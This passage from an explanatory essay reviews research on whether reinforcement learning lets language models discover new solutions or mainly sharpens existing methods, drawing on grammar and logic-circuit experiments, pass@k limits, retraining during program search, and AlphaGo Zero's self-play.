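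Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Early in training it mostly got better at applying single rules, and later it began combining them. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. These shortcuts overtook single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

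Most of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, and none were as hard as those in the two hardest test groups. The model had evidently learned shortcuts on problems where it could earn a reward, then applied them to problems it had always failed before. Selection worked through intermediate steps, as it did with Dawkins's rare beetle.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. This most closely matches retraining a proposer on the changes that selection kept. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, and many of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. A successful attempt can contain a useless or mistaken step, and imitation trains the model to repeat it. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can discourage steps that are more common in failed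 attempts than in successful ones.

An artificial grammar is very different from software, but the main result also held when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before training, the model rarely produced certain short solutions in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it could find them within 16.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that models gain new abilities by getting better at the separate parts of a task. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in three attempts, even though none of the steps is new to it.

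In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could perform every step of a task reliably and still fail to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, the models made large gains from reinforcement learning. Qu argues that whether training extends a model's abilities depends on what the model can already do, and that this explains why studies of different models and tasks seem to disagree.

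Some studies also disagree because they measure different things. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that hadn't finished its initial training. The model's scores improved whether it had one attempt or 32, whereas supervised training followed by reinforcement learning mainly improved reliability. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, whose original models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the ones trained with reinforcement learning.

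Pass@k is also a limited measure of proposal bias because it counts solved problems without distinguishing how the model solved them. A model could lose every method but one and keep the same score. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that a better score can't show that training preserved what a model could do before. The score also wouldn't change if a model found an unfamiliar solution to a problem it could already solve.

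The evidence suggests that retraining a model on test results usually strengthens its existing methods and can make some rarer ones harder to reach. Retraining can also produce solutions that the original model would almost never find, if the model can first earn rewards for simpler versions. The clearest examples are new combinations of familiar steps, like the "standard ideas" that AlphaEvolve recombined. All these studies used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models with longer training may behave differently.

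### Retraining while a search is running

SOAR (2025), ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) are program-search systems that retrain the model during the search. The training method matters because a search depends on its best candidate, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves their average quality.

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised training on solutions. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the reinforcement-learning version solved 41% and the supervised version 36%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-learning version solved 55%, the supervised version 67%, and the original model 63%. A loop that tests one candidate per round would therefore do better with the reinforcement-learning version, but a loop that tests 256 would do better with either of the other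 two models.

These figures come from many separate problems, and a search on one problem may behave differently. But retraining could easily help a search at first and limit it later, by making the proposer very good at varying its current approach. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping the retraining early or adding examples of the methods the proposer is losing. An archive of old programs could supply those examples, so it might preserve variety in what the proposer suggests as well as in the parents the loop can choose from.

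### Learning without human examples

Yue and colleagues contrast language models with game-playing systems, which have discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random moves in the board game Go and learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, until it was stronger than any human player. It rediscovered standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer some variations that people hadn't used.

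The task itself must have favoured the human-like openings, as with the techniques rediscovered in *AutoML-Zero*. AlphaGo Zero's later play shows that a system can also adopt human-like strategies and later move to others.

Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A turn offers at most 361 places to play, so even a random player has a reasonable chance of trying any given move. Every game also has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a useful signal. But a network that wrote random characters would almost never produce a working Python program, so nearly all its attempts would get the same zero reward. Language models avoid that problem by first learning from human code, which also gives them their proposal bias.

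The grammar experiment suggests a possible way to build a competent proposer without training it on human code. Its model learned the basic rules from computer-generated examples, with no human text, and then discovered its own shortcuts. If researchers could train a coding model on generated programs in the same way, they could compare it with a model trained on human code. Some human influence would remain, because people would still have designed the programming language and the program generator.
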